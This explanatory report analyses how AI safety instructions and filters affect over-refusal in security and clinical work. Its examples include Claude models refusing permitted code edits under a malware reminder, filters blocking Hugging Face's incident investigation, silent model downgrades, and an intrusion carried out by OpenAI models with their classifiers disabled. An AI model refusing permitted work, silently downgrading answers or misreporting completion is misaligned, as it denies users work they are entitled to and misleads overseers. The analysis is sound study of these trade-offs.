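Anthropic has kept running this test, but the requests, the instructions and the scores have all changed. *Claude Code*, an independent web page summarizing the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, shows the first change. It gives results without the file reminder for Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6, and with it for Sonnet 4.6. Without the reminder, Opus 4.6 completed 93.84% of permitted requests and refused 83.31% of malicious ones.

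In February, Opus 4.6 had refused 99.59% of malicious requests with the reminder and the system prompt. The 16-point difference may not be due to the reminder, because the should-refuse set had changed in between. According to the page, the set now included requests to create ransomware, which earlier models handled badly, and harder requests can lower the refusal rate as much as a missing instruction can.

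By May 2026, Anthropic had stopped using the reminder altogether. According to the Opus 4.8 card, the company began by removing it from models "where it did not provide a measurable security benefit" and later concluded that it no longer helped any model in Claude Code. Some developers had complained about the reminder, but Anthropic gives the lack of benefit as its reason. The card does not include the comparison behind this conclusion, so outsiders cannot tell how small the benefit was or whether removing the reminder changed success on permitted work.

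This decision is a useful precedent for reviewing a clause because Anthropic based it on the instruction's effect on security as well as on permitted work.

The Opus 4.8 card uses 61 malicious requests instead of 49, along with 61 permitted ones, and applies the system prompt to every model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5, published a month later, describes the test the same way but reports different scores for older models.

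| Model | Permitted: May card | Permitted: June card | Malicious refused: May card | Malicious refused: June card |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | 92.88% | 97.33% | 89.34% | 76.60% |
| Mythos Preview | 91.12% | 89.16% | 95.41% | 96.21% |
| Opus 4.7 | 91.83% | – | 91.15% | – |
| Opus 4.8 | 92.12% | 94.84% | 95.08% | 95.24% |
| Sonnet 5 | – | 91.55% | – | 92.37% |
| Mythos 5 | – | 99.64% | – | 90.25% |

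Anthropic attributes the differences to updates to the evaluation but does not list the updates. Sonnet 4.6's score on permitted requests rose by 4.45 points between May and June, though the model had not changed. That is more than Opus 4.6 gained from its instructions in February. Comparisons between models are therefore only reliable within a single card. None of the later cards shows results without the system prompt, so the test no longer measures the effect of instructions.

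The June card is still evidence about the effect of training, because all its models had the same system prompt and the differences between them probably come from the models themselves. Sonnet 5 refused 15.77 percentage points more of the malicious requests than Sonnet 4.6 did, but completed 5.78 points fewer of the permitted ones. If the sample is taken to be just the 61 permitted requests, the standard error of that drop is about 4.1 points, so the drop could be partly chance.

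The other models' results suggest that such a loss is avoidable. Opus 4.8 did better than Sonnet 5 on both measures. Mythos 5 completed 99.64% of permitted requests and refused 90.25% of malicious ones, only about 2 percentage points fewer than Sonnet 5. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 refused malicious coding requests at rates similar to other recent models and continued to help with dual-use security work.

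### Scores with the filters on and off

The Claude Code test leaves out the filters that may apply when customers use the product, so a model can score above 90% on permitted requests while a working tester is still blocked often. Anthropic ran several of its cybersecurity benchmarks with and without filters, which gives some idea of the size of the difference.

On CyberGym, a model receives a general description of a known flaw in open-source software and has to reproduce it. The benchmark has 1,507 tasks, and Anthropic allowed one attempt at each. In a test using the Firefox browser, the model has to turn known crashes into a working attack in a restricted environment, and it gets half marks for partial progress.

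| Test and measure | Model | Filters off | Filters on |
|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym: flaws reproduced | Opus 4.7 | 73.1% | 7.1% |
| | Opus 4.8 | 78.8% | 1.0% |
| | Sonnet 5 | 52.7% | 0% |
| Firefox: at least partial success | Opus 4.7 | 35.2% | 0% |
| | Opus 4.8 | 68.8% | 0% |
| | Sonnet 5 | 13.2% | 0% |

These differences are far larger than any in the Claude Code test. With the filters on, Opus 4.8 lost 77.8 points on CyberGym, more than Opus 4.7 did, even though the newer model was more capable without them. The loss was less complete on a third benchmark, in which the model looks for unknown flaws in open-source projects. Opus 4.8 reached a middle grade on 18.1% of targets without filters and 4.9% with them.

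The scores do not measure over-refusal. Anthropic's filters block prohibited uses, such as developing computer worms, and by default also block high-risk dual-use work, such as developing exploits. They normally allow other dual-use work, such as finding vulnerabilities. Much of the Firefox test involves developing exploits, so a score of zero is to be expected under Anthropic's rules.

CyberGym is harder to classify, and Anthropic does not say which category its tasks fall into. Reproducing a known flaw is close to finding vulnerabilities, which the filters allow, and penetration testers do it routinely to confirm that a client's system is exposed. It also produces something that triggers the flaw, which may be why the filters block it. Without verified access, penetration testers may therefore be unable to use the model for a large part of their job.

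The length of these tasks may also magnify the loss. An agent working on a software flaw may take dozens of steps, and one block can end the attempt. If a filter has a probability b of blocking each step and the attempt needs n steps, the chance of finishing without a block is

(1 − b)ⁿ

With a 10% chance of a block at each of 40 steps, the agent would finish only about 1.5% of the time. This example is invented, since Anthropic does not publish block rates per step, but it shows how a filter that looks moderate when tested on single requests can stop nearly all long tasks. Refusals by the model add up over many steps in the same way. The Scale AI researchers raise a related concern about automated defenders: a person can reword a refused request, but an agent may leave a system exposed and still report that it has finished.

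Those researchers argue that such restrictions favour attackers, who can use models without them. The argument is strongest when unrestricted models can do the task equally well. They did not test attackers or unrestricted tools, so their data cannot show whether the restrictions do favour attackers. The CyberGym scores show why a provider might keep the restrictions anyway. Without filters, Opus 4.8 could reproduce more than three quarters of the known flaws in the benchmark for anyone who asked, including people with no right to test the software.

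Trained refusals remain when the filters are turned off. Without filters, Sonnet 5 scored 52.7% on CyberGym, below the 65.2% of its predecessor, Sonnet 4.6, although Anthropic judges Sonnet 5 to be generally stronger at security. Anthropic treats the lower score as a difference in capability, but trained refusals could account for some of the drop, since Sonnet 5 also declined more permitted security requests in Claude Code. Anthropic keeps "helpful-only" versions of its models, which have had less safety training or none, and running CyberGym on that version of Sonnet 5 would show how much of the drop they explain.

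## What security practitioners report

Anthropic chose the requests in its own tests, whereas security workers write about requests that came up in their jobs, sometimes just after an attack. But people rarely publish accounts of requests that went smoothly, so the reports from April to August 2026 are better evidence of how refusals hinder work than of how often they happen.

The weight each report deserves depends on what stopped the work, which could be a clause in the instructions, the model's training or a filter. It also depends on whether anyone counted the successful requests, what the person reporting stands to gain, and how the developer responded.

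### The malware reminder in Claude Code

Only one of the main complaints concerns a safety clause, the reminder that Claude Code attached to every file it read. The reminder was among the instructions in Anthropic's February test of Opus 4.6. According to rentierdigital's *Opus 4.7 Refuses to Edit Code It Just Read*, a developer's blog post, it warned that the file might contain malware and told the model to look for signs of it and alert the user if it found any. The last sentence was "You MUST refuse to improve or augment the code."

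The condition "if you determine that this file is malware" is in the sentence about alerting the user, and the ban has no condition. Most people would still take the ban to apply only to malware, but a model that follows the text literally will refuse to edit a file even after checking it and finding it harmless.

Claude Code users reported this behaviour on GitHub. In issue 49363, a developer split one job among five subagents, which are helper agents that work in parallel. All five used the same model and prompt, but three refused and two finished. One that refused said that system reminders took precedence over the user's instructions. In issue 53207, a model restated the reminder as two separate rules, one to check for malware and one not to modify any code.

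The exact text is uncertain. The blogger presents the quotation as verbatim, but the reminder in issue 49363 has different wording.

An earlier complaint, issue 47027, was labelled "fixed in v2.1.92", but by 19 April users were reporting the same refusals in version 2.1.111. The blogger blames Opus 4.7, which Anthropic released on 16 April and advertised as following instructions more literally. The blogger's theory is that older models had supplied the missing condition themselves. This fits the timing of the later complaints but not the earlier one, because by the blogger's own dates the first fix came two months before Opus 4.7, so an older model must have had the problem too. The blogger adds that Anthropic has not confirmed the cause and that a filter may have contributed.

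In issue 17601, a developer reports recording the traffic between Claude Code and Anthropic's servers and counting 10,040 reminders in 32 days, about 314 a day. None of the files was malware. The blogger estimates the waste at about 5.3 million tokens, or $133, a month.

These figures do not fit together well:

- **Tokens per reminder.** The claimed total implies about 530 tokens for each reminder. Users have also given a figure of about 400 tokens per read, which would make 4.0 million in all.
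- **Length of the text.** The quoted reminder has 45 words, or perhaps 60 tokens, which would make only 0.6 million. The full text was longer, since it also told the model not to mention the reminder to the user. The larger total may include the model's analysis of each file as well.
- **Price.** The dollar figure implies $25 per million tokens, two and a half times what Anthropic later charged for input to Fable 5. The calculation may have used an output price for text that was mostly input. If output cost five times as much as input, as it did for Fable 5, the true cost would be nearer $27.

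Finding no malware in 10,040 reads does not show that the reminder was useless, because one developer's ordinary projects were never likely to contain any. Anthropic presumably wrote the clause for people who would ask Claude Code to improve malicious programs, so evidence about its benefit has to come from such requests.

The count is also a poor measure of refusals, because the developer counted reminders, not the reads that ended in a refusal. The clearest refusal rate in these complaints is three out of five subagents in issue 49363, with an exact 95% confidence interval of 15% to 95%. The developer did not rerun the five subagents without the reminder, so the result does not show how much the reminder changed the refusal rate.

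In *Regression*, a Hacker News discussion of the fault, a user described failed sessions on Claude Managed Agents, Anthropic's hosted service for running agents. Claude analysed a file, concluded that it was not malware, and then quit because it took the reminder as a ban on writing code. Anthropic charged for every such session, and the user could not delete the clause because Anthropic's service inserted it.

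Several commenters suspected that Anthropic profits from wasted tokens. Others replied that the company was short of computing capacity and that flat-rate subscriptions give it a reason to save tokens. One called the reminder an insurance policy that users paid for and that protected Anthropic, which is a fair description of the trade-off whatever the motive.

This is the best-supported complaint of the group, and the only one in which the model's developer removed the instruction. Several developers had captured the reminder, and Anthropic had dropped it by May 2026, citing its lack of benefit. The main claim therefore doesn't rest on the word of the people complaining, who had something to gain. The customer wanted the fault fixed, and the blog post ends by promoting a template for writing instructions.

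The blogger recommends putting the condition before the ban and telling the model to proceed normally otherwise. This works for malware because the model can inspect the file. The blogger admits having no good solution for rules that depend on whether a user intends harm, which a model cannot check in the same way.

### Complaints about filters in April and June

Other users ran into filters that spring. Issue 50162, which rentierdigital also covers, describes a user who was taking part in a bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders to find flaws, and had put the programme's authorization in the model's context. The work ran on Opus 4.6 on 15 April but failed on 17 April, after Anthropic had introduced new cybersecurity safeguards with Opus 4.7. The user was still on Opus 4.6, so new training is unlikely to be the cause. A filter is the most likely cause, though a change to Claude Code's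 system prompt could have had the same effect.

The same month, Helton (2026), in *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, described a block on a much more ordinary request. Helton, a security practitioner, had asked Claude Code to help find interesting patterns in new options for git hooks, which are scripts that run automatically when a programmer saves or shares code. Helton got the message in the title instead, and its wording suggests that a filter blocked the request. The question was clearly harmless but sounded like security work. It is only one request, though, and Helton's account does not establish how many similar questions went through.

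The most prominent June complaints about Claude Fable 5 were about the US government's withdrawal of the model, although they are often cited as evidence of over-refusal. The government took Fable 5 offline after three days, according to Towards AI's *Claude Fable 5 Arrived, Then the US Government Took It Offline*. It acted after reports that users had found a way past the model's cybersecurity safeguards. In Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026), dozens of security leaders warned that the withdrawal could weaken American defences. Alex Stamos, Facebook's former security chief, told Axios that the government had set a precedent "that American models can't do defensive security research". He was criticizing the order to withdraw the whole model, not a loss caused by a safety clause or filter.

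Another June complaint did concern Anthropic's own restrictions, but on machine-learning work. Fortune (2026) covered a backlash over Fable 5 downgrading some of these requests without telling the user. Anthropic said the limits did not affect "the vast majority of coding and ML work", but changed course after the criticism. The dispute matters to security teams because a silent downgrade is hard to detect, and a user who doesn't know that a weaker model answered will blame a poor result on the requested model or the prompt.

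### The Hugging Face investigation

The most widely cited case came in July 2026, when an AI agent broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Staff wanted to use language models to reconstruct what had happened from a record of more than 17,000 of the intruder's actions, according to the company's *Security incident disclosure* (16 July 2026).

They first tried models that run on the providers' servers. The work required submitting large volumes of real attack commands, and the providers' safeguards blocked the requests. The company wrote that these safeguards "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker". The staff switched to GLM-5.2 from the Chinese company Z.ai, an open-weight model, which means that anyone can download the trained model and run it. They ran it on their own computers. With this approach, Hugging Face did in hours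 work that usually takes days. The switch also kept the intruder's data, and the passwords and keys in it, inside the company.

In a longer report on 27 July, Hugging Face named the blocked models as Anthropic's Claude Opus and Fable, which "refused a large part of that work" (Forlini, 2026, *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, Fortune). *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (noze, 2026), a summary of the same report, adds that the safeguards treated analysing how an attack program works the same as launching it.

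The refused work was important because the intruder had disguised much of its data. A plain search of the logs found only a quarter of the passwords and keys that investigators recovered after decoding the data, and GLM-5.2 did much of the decoding. A company without another model or a specialist might have replaced only that quarter, and the intruder could still have used the rest.

What stopped the work is less clear. Hugging Face first wrote that safeguards had blocked the requests, which suggests a filter, and later that the models had refused, which could also mean a trained refusal. Fable 5 has cybersecurity filters, so a filter is likely for that model at least. A safety clause is unlikely to have been the cause, so deleting one would probably not have helped. Staff used the providers' APIs, not the consumer apps, and Hugging Face mentions no instructions of its own.

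The scale of the loss is also uncertain. The only measure of how much the models refused is "a large part". The 17,000 figure is the number of actions the intruder took, not the number of requests staff sent to a model. Hugging Face's disclosure doesn't indicate how much time the company lost in switching or whether it had verified access, which might have reduced the number of blocks.

Hugging Face has a commercial interest in the story because its business depends on open models. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*, reports that its chief executive, Clem Delangue, had previously opposed US restrictions on such models. He told her that open models let defenders work "without asking anyone's permission". Yet the company wrote in its disclosure that the episode is not an argument against safety measures on hosted models, and that it was passing its experience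 on to the providers. It would have had little reason to include that if it only wanted to promote open models.

OpenAI, whose models had carried out the attack, confirmed that Hugging Face was already reconstructing it with open-source models when OpenAI staff made contact. This supports the claim about GLM-5.2 but not the claim about refusals. Forlini's two articles include no comment from Anthropic on the case.

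David Sacks, formerly the Trump administration's AI adviser, used the case to argue against limiting American models on tasks that Chinese models handle without difficulty. But the intrusion came from OpenAI's models. According to the extracts in skybrian-links' *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, OpenAI had turned off its safety classifiers and reduced the models' refusals for an internal test of their hacking ability. The incident is therefore evidence of what a leading model may do without these restrictions, as well as of how restrictions hinder an investigator.

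### What security firms said in July

Other security companies made similar complaints in interviews that TechCrunch published on 23 July. Antipov (2026) described them in Russian three days later in *Хочешь проверить эксплойт — сначала докажи ИИ, что не злодей*.

Chris Anley, chief scientist at the security consultancy NCC Group, explained that it is difficult to confirm that a flaw is dangerous without trying to exploit it. A suspected flaw may be unreachable in practice or depend on a rare configuration. A controlled attack shows how urgent the repair is, and a second one shows whether the repair worked. If a model explains the flaw but won't help test it, the client still doesn't know whether to act. This explains why testers need help with attacks, but it is not a measure of how often models refuse to give it.

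Some in the industry also said that models are inconsistent even for users with verified access. The same request may get a detailed answer one day and a shortened one or a refusal on another. If that is right, trying a task only once under each prompt could mislead a tester about the effect of changing the prompt.

The strongest complaint came from an employee of a smartphone component maker that has no verified access. The employee said the model stops as soon as it recognizes a security task, making it almost useless for finding flaws. The behaviour sounds like a filter, but the source is anonymous and gave no numbers.

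Paolo Stagno, chief technology officer of Crowdfense, which trades in undisclosed software flaws, gave a different reason for avoiding hosted models. His colleagues use hosted models mainly to work out how programs function. They prefer to use local models to find flaws and develop attacks, so that the material never leaves the company. An unknown flaw can be worth hundreds of thousands or millions of dollars, and a leak would put users at risk before a repair exists. Crowdfense would have reason to do this work locally even if hosted models never refused, so its use of local models should not count as a loss from safety measures.

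Chris Thompson, who heads the security company RemoteThreat, argued that the restrictions push law-abiding specialists towards Chinese open models such as GLM. The Hugging Face case is one example, but Antipov's account, including Thompson's statement, does not show how many firms have switched, or how many did so because of refusals rather than privacy or price.

Several of these speakers work for companies whose jobs would be easier with fewer restrictions. That gives them a reason to stress the worst cases, though it doesn't make them wrong. Antipov also reports that some researchers did not consider the filters a serious obstacle. They use models to explain unfamiliar code, automate routine analysis or write small tools, and they look for the flaws themselves. Both groups may be right, because the loss depends on which tasks a person gives the model. A firm that has models test flaws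 as well as explain code should expect a larger loss than one that uses them only for preparation.

Anthropic defended verified access as a way to block clearly malicious operations, such as ransomware and mass data theft, without cutting researchers off from dual-use abilities. OpenAI takes a similar position and accepts that approved users will still have some requests blocked. It is unclear from either response whether the particular refusals were mistakes under the companies' own rules, and the speakers did not publish the original requests needed to check.

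### The "safety penalty"

In August, a researcher at Cisco Talos, the threat research group of the network company Cisco, named the complaint in *The safety penalty* (Bianco, 2026). The term refers to the friction that arises when safeguards designed for the general public obstruct legitimate security work. After each refusal, an analyst has to go back to doing the job by hand, which is most harmful during an attack.

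Bianco argues that the trade-off in using hosted models has become worse for defenders. Most security teams cannot build or run a leading model themselves, so they depend on a few providers. Until recently, hosted models were so much better than open ones that their restrictions were worth accepting. Now, he writes, open models have closed most of the gap, while the newest hosted models have tighter restrictions. Attackers can choose a model that doesn't refuse.

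Whether the gap has closed depends on which hosted model a defender can use. GLM-5.2 is roughly level with Claude Opus 4.8, according to a Business Insider comparison that Forlini cites. Fable 5 is stronger, and Towards AI reports that it scored 29.3% on FrontierCode Diamond, a difficult programming test, while Opus 4.8 scored 13.4%. But defenders without verified access lost that advantage on blocked cybersecurity requests, which went to Opus 4.8 at launch, so Bianco's argument is strongest for them. These are general comparisons, and a security team would need to compare the models on its own tasks.

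Bianco gives no refusal count. His evidence that refusals harm defenders is the Hugging Face case and the student competition study, so his essay should not count as a third independent source. He also writes that switching to GLM-5.2 delayed Hugging Face's response, but the company's July disclosure mentions no delay and describes the analysis as much faster than usual. He is more convincing when he argues that few companies could follow Hugging Face's example, because its business is hosting open models and most companies have neither the equipment nor the expertise to change models during an attack.

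Evidence about attackers is scarcer. *Captured Logs Reveal Hackers Using Claude and Codex to Breach Companies*, a report by investigators of breaches at 14 or more companies, has one of the few counts of policy violation notices. The investigators found ten in more than 1,000 attacker sessions, one from OpenAI's Codex, running GPT-5.2-Codex, and nine from Claude Opus 4.5. They also triggered several Claude policy violations while building a tool to analyse the logs.

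This supports the complaint that safeguards can hinder defenders while letting attackers through. It also complicates the claim that attackers avoid restrictions by using open models, because these attackers used hosted ones. But the logs come from attackers who broke into companies with a model's help, so anyone the safeguards stopped early would be less likely to appear in them. The models were also older than Opus 4.7 and Fable 5, which have newer cybersecurity safeguards. The investigators' blocks come without a total number of requests, so the rates at which attackers and investigators were blocked cannot be compared.

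Bianco recommends that security teams measure how often their models refuse. Antipov (2026), summarizing Bianco's essay in *ИИ отказался расследовать инцидент*, lists this as its first practical step, before arranging a backup model. Few of the accounts from 2026 include such a measurement. To be useful, a team's log has to include both successful and failed requests, and the system prompt in use at the time.

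## Clinical questions: dosing and triage

Medicine has more measurements than security and fewer public complaints. Researchers have tested models on thousands of health questions, often with doctors deciding what a good answer contains, but hardly anyone has tested the effect of a safety clause.

Cautious instructions affect dosing and triage questions differently. In a dosing question, the clinician needs a number, a ceiling or a verdict on whether two drugs interact. If a clause makes the model withhold this information or refer the clinician to a doctor, the clinician still has no answer. In a triage question, the model decides how urgently a patient needs care. A cautious clause rarely stops a model from triaging, but it tends to push the model towards the more urgent option. This reduces under-triage (judging a case less urgent than it is) and increases over-triage (judging it more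 urgent). Some cases have more than one acceptable answer, so *Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?* (2026) counts an error only when the model's choice falls outside the acceptable range.

No published experiment appears to have tested a model on clinicians' own questions with and without a clause telling it to refuse. The closest evidence is a test on over-the-counter painkillers in which researchers added a cautionary instruction and left the rest of the prompt unchanged. The next closest is a triage experiment in which researchers also changed one part of the prompt, but the new text stated how bad each kind of mistake would be rather than asking for caution directly. Studies that compare answers given to patients and doctors, or count refusals when there is no clause, are weaker evidence because the researchers did not change the instructions.

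### A reminder to take care with doses

In *Can I Take Another Dose?*, Kousar, Han and colleagues (2026) collected 230 consumer questions about acetaminophen (paracetamol) and ibuprofen, most of them from Reddit. Two annotators classified each question using the official drug labels. The dose was permitted in 74 questions and broke a limit in 114. In the other 42, the user left out essential information, such as the time of the last dose. Eight models answered every question five times, and the researchers used each model's most common answer.

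They then ran the questions again with a reminder to check the drug's strength, earlier doses, the time since the last dose and the 24-hour total, and to look for missing information. The reminder is an instruction to take care, so it is a safety clause, although it doesn't require refusals.

With the reminder, all eight models approved fewer prohibited doses. Overall accuracy fell in four models and rose in four, with a median change of −0.2 points. Converting the published percentages into counts shows a much larger effect on the 188 questions that had a definite answer. In each cell of the table, the first figure is without the reminder and the second is with it.

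| Model | All questions right (of 230) | Answerable questions right (of 188) | Prohibited doses approved (of 114) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 143 → 71 | 114 → 31 | 26 → 0 |
| GPT-5.6-terra | 126 → 98 | 93 → 58 | 17 → 6 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 125 → 129 | 121 → 115 | 55 → 53 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 133 → 145 | 126 → 120 | 28 → 17 |
| All eight models | 53.7% → 48.4% | 57.6% → 45.0% | 31.3% → 21.7% |

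All eight models got fewer answerable questions right with the reminder. Four still improved overall because they gained more on the 42 incomplete questions, where "not enough information" was the correct answer. GPT-5.4-mini gave that answer so often that its overall accuracy, 30.9%, was lower than if it had approved every dose.

The reminder helps a consumer who forgets to mention when they took the last tablet, but a pharmacist who supplies every detail asks only answerable questions. If those questions behaved like the ones in this test, the reminder would lower scores by 12.6 points on average and by 44 points with GPT-5.4-mini. Some of these errors are less serious than others, because a model that wrongly replies "not enough information" about a prohibited dose hasn't approved the dose.

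Giving the models a sheet of dosing facts raised accuracy in all eight, by a median of 3.7 points, but made six worse at noticing missing information. With both the facts and the reminder, GPT-5.4-mini scored 60.4% and approved 14.9% of prohibited doses, compared with 62.2% and 22.8% with neither. Adding the facts therefore restored most of the accuracy the model lost with the reminder alone, but it also led the model to approve more prohibited doses than with the reminder alone.

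The test covers questions from the public about adult doses of two common drugs. Clinicians ask about prescription drugs, kidney function and interactions, where the correct answer is harder to look up, so the loss on their questions may be larger or smaller.

### How often models refuse medical questions

Rates of outright refusal range from zero to nearly 100%, mainly because the questions differed so much. In *HealMed* (2026), a medical test in nine languages, GPT-4o refused 0.44% of open-ended questions, GPT-5.4 refused 0.06% and Gemini-3-Flash refused none. A reply counted as a refusal only if it contained no substantive information. GPT-4o refused nothing in English or German, and nearly all its refusals were in Swahili and Zulu. *Faithfulness vs. Safety* (2026) used a model to check 1,600 answers to questions about medical evidence for refusals and found none.

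Models refused more often on mental health, and some of the requests they refused came from clinicians. HealthBench is OpenAI's test of 5,000 health conversations, developed with 262 physicians from 60 countries. According to the survey *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025), models' worst-case scores on it are about a third lower than their averages, and their weak points include handling emergencies and asking for missing context. *HealthBench-Psych* (2026) grades 20 models on 610 mental health conversations from HealthBench. Claude Opus 5 refused 10 (1.6%), Claude Fable 5 refused 3, and no other model refused any.

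Most of Opus 5's refusals were of questions about psychiatric medication or requests about patient care written in a clinician's voice. Those are the requests a psychiatric ward would send, so its refusal rate would probably be higher than 1.6%. The refusals had little effect on the overall score. Leaving them out raised it to 0.631, within the original margin of error, and if all ten scored zero, they lowered the average by only about 0.01. The choice of grader mattered far more, since the most lenient of the three graders scored about 0.12 higher than the strictest.

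Fable 5 refused far more in *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems* (2026). It refused questions on five of eight medical benchmarks, at rates from 8.0% to 99.4%. In two exam-style tests, the refusals were concentrated in basic science and pharmacology. In a test on rare diseases, it refused nearly every case of inborn metabolic disease but answered many more of the autoimmune cases. The most likely cause is the model's biology and chemistry filter, which Anthropic has since loosened.

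The highest refusal rates across many models come from *Health-ORSC-Bench* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026). The researchers used a language model to turn harmful health prompts into harmless ones that still sound risky, then tested 30 models on them with no system prompt. On a "hard" subset, GPT-5 refused 66.8%, Claude Opus 4.1 refused 50.1% and Qwen-Plus refused 0.1%. These rates are high partly because a prompt entered the hard subset only if at least 10 of the same 30 models had refused it. The prompts also began as requests about topics such as drug abuse and self-harm, so they are a poor sample of the questions a hospital pharmacist usually asks. The results are better evidence of how much models differ than of how often models refuse clinicians.

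### An invented triage clause

Suppose a telephone advice service uses a model to triage 1,000 patients, of whom 50 have an emergency. Without a safety instruction, the model detects 90% of the emergencies and correctly reassures 85% of the other patients. The service then adds an instruction such as "If in doubt, send the patient to the emergency department." The model now detects 98% of the emergencies but correctly reassures 65% of the other patients.

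With the clause, the model catches 49 emergencies instead of 45, but it also sends about 333 patients to hospital needlessly instead of 143. Whether that counts as an improvement depends on how the results are scored.

| Score | Without the clause | With the clause | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients triaged correctly | 85.2% | 66.6% | Without |
| Average of detection and reassurance | 87.5% | 81.5% | Without |
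| Emergencies detected | 90% | 98% | With |
| Total harm, if a missed emergency is as bad as 5 needless referrals | 168 | 338 | Without |
| Total harm, if a missed emergency is as bad as 100 needless referrals | 643 | 433 | With |

The clause lowers the score by 18.6 points on the first row, so a prompt optimizer scoring on that row would delete it. On the third row, the clause raises the score by 8 points.

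The last two rows state how bad the two mistakes are, which is a medical judgement that the other scores leave unstated. The clause breaks even when a missed emergency is as bad as 190 ÷ 4 = 47.5 needless referrals. More generally,

break-even ratio = (fall in reassurance ÷ rise in detection) × (non-emergencies ÷ emergencies)

which here is (0.20 ÷ 0.08) × (950 ÷ 50) = 47.5. The ratio depends heavily on who the patients are. In a hospital department where 300 of every 1,000 patients have an emergency, the same clause with the same effect on the model would break even at 5.8. A test in which half the cases are emergencies would put it at 2.5. A clause can therefore look like a bargain on a benchmark and be a nuisance on an advice line.

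The clause barely improves the model's ability to tell patients with an emergency from those without one, raising the signal detection measure d′ from 2.3 to 2.4. Nearly all of the change comes from the model referring patients on weaker evidence, since only 4 of the 194 extra patients it sends to hospital (about 2%) have an emergency.

### ChatGPT Health

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a consumer health service, in January 2026. The first independent safety evaluation appeared the following month, according to Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026). In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ashwin Ramaswamy and colleagues used 60 written cases, each in 16 versions that varied details such as the patient's sex and race. They compared the 960 responses with urgency levels set by physicians.

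The service under-triaged 52% of emergencies. It advised some patients with diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication, to see a doctor within a day or two, but it recognized textbook emergencies such as stroke. When the message played down the symptoms, the odds that the advice would shift towards less urgent care were 11.7 times as high, according to Epocrates' *ChatGPT under-triages high‑risk emergencies in structured evaluation* (2026).

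*Artificial Intelligence Health Tools for the General Public Fall Short*, an article from the American Academy of Family Physicians, reports that the same service also over-triaged 65% of the non-urgent cases. A clause that pushes every answer towards urgency would reduce under-triage but make over-triage worse.

The 52% rate comes from 64 responses to only four different emergencies, each presented in 16 versions. If the service got two of the four wrong in every version, the rate would be 50%. The study is good evidence that the service can miss emergencies, but it doesn't establish how often it misses them in general. OpenAI has not published the service's system prompt, so outsiders cannot tell whether a safety clause contributed to either error.

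### Stating the cost of a missed emergency

Yamin, Kelly and colleagues (2026) used the same cases in *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models* to test whether the problem was medical knowledge or the willingness to refer. They asked each model for the probability that the patient needed emergency care and, in a separate conversation, for a yes-or-no decision on going to the emergency department.

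Decision theory connects the two answers. A doctor who wants to minimize expected harm should refer a patient when the probability of an emergency is above

cost of a needless referral ÷ (cost of a needless referral + cost of a missed emergency)

If a missed emergency is ten times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 1 ÷ 11, or about 9%. If the two mistakes are equally bad, it is 50%. The researchers compared each model's probabilities with its decisions to work out the ratio those decisions implied. They then stated the ratio in the prompt, using seven values from 1:100 to 100:1, and reran the cases on 18 combinations of model and reasoning setting.

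The models knew the medicine well enough. They ranked emergencies above other cases 95% to 99% of the time. Their default decisions varied, however. GPT-5.4, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Claude Fable 5 caught 94% to 100% of emergencies and sent 12% to 28% of the other patients to the emergency department. ChatGPT Health had caught 48% and sent about 10%. (The 65% over-triage rate is higher because it counts any advice that was too urgent, not only needless trips to an emergency department.)

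When the prompt stated a ratio of five or ten to one, GPT-5-mini, the model that reportedly ran ChatGPT Health, referred roughly 50% more of the emergencies with no rise in needless referrals. On a larger set of 1,248 cases that counted borderline patients as emergencies, it referred about 30% more of them, and needless referrals rose slightly. In the invented example, caution reduces one error by increasing the other, because a consistent model moves along a fixed trade-off. GPT-5-mini's default decisions were worse than its own probabilities justified, so a clear instruction could reduce one error without increasing the other.

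A clause does not always work this well. With reasoning turned off, GPT-5-mini and the DeepSeek models hardly responded to the stated ratio. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 moved in the right direction but by less than the prompt specified, especially at extreme ratios. Yamin and colleagues gave the models explicit numbers, whereas a typical safety clause is worded more like "err on the side of caution" and leaves the model to decide how far. Nobody has measured what ratio such a sentence produces. If a model already refers 94% of emergencies, more caution can add few correct referrals, but it can still send many more healthy people to hospital.

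They recommend that evaluators report a model's results across the whole range of ratios instead of at its default setting. A hospital that has done this can see the effect of a clause and decide whether it wants the model to operate at that point in the range.

Developers of dedicated triage software must also choose how to weigh under-triage against over-triage in training. *CRS-Triage* (2026) trained a system on emergency department records and varied the penalty for each error. Penalizing both equally slightly improved the overall score but raised under-triage above its previous 9.6%. The researchers considered a penalty three times as heavy for under-triage a practical balance.

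Some triage errors are much worse than others, so counting them is not enough either. *ELICITED* (2026) scored models on a five-level urgency scale and looked separately at severe under-triage, where a model placed a patient from one of the two most urgent levels in one of the two least urgent. Models that made more errors did not always make worse ones, so the models' ranking depended on which measure was used. GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5 reported lower confidence when they made a severe error, which could warn a nurse to check.

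### Advice that models leave out

Caution can do harm when it shortens a plan that a clinician asked for in full. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) describes a test built from 100 real consultations in which a primary care doctor at Stanford had written to a specialist. Each consultation had ten variants with irrelevant details changed. Twenty-nine physicians rated 4,249 possible actions, such as ordering a test or starting a drug, by how much a patient would suffer if the doctor took an inappropriate action or left out an appropriate one.

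Across 20 general models and 4 clinical tools, the share of cases in which the advice could have caused severe harm ranged from 2.9% to 24.6%. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions. A hypothetical adviser that recommended nothing would have risked severe harm in 37% of cases, more than any system tested.

That comparison gives a rough estimate of the harm from a refusal. Suppose a model's advice risks severe harm in 10% of cases, and a new clause makes it refuse a random tenth of all cases. If each refusal is as bad as doing nothing, the rate rises to 0.9 × 10% + 0.1 × 37% = 12.7%. The true increase is probably smaller, because a doctor who gets a refusal can still ask the specialist.

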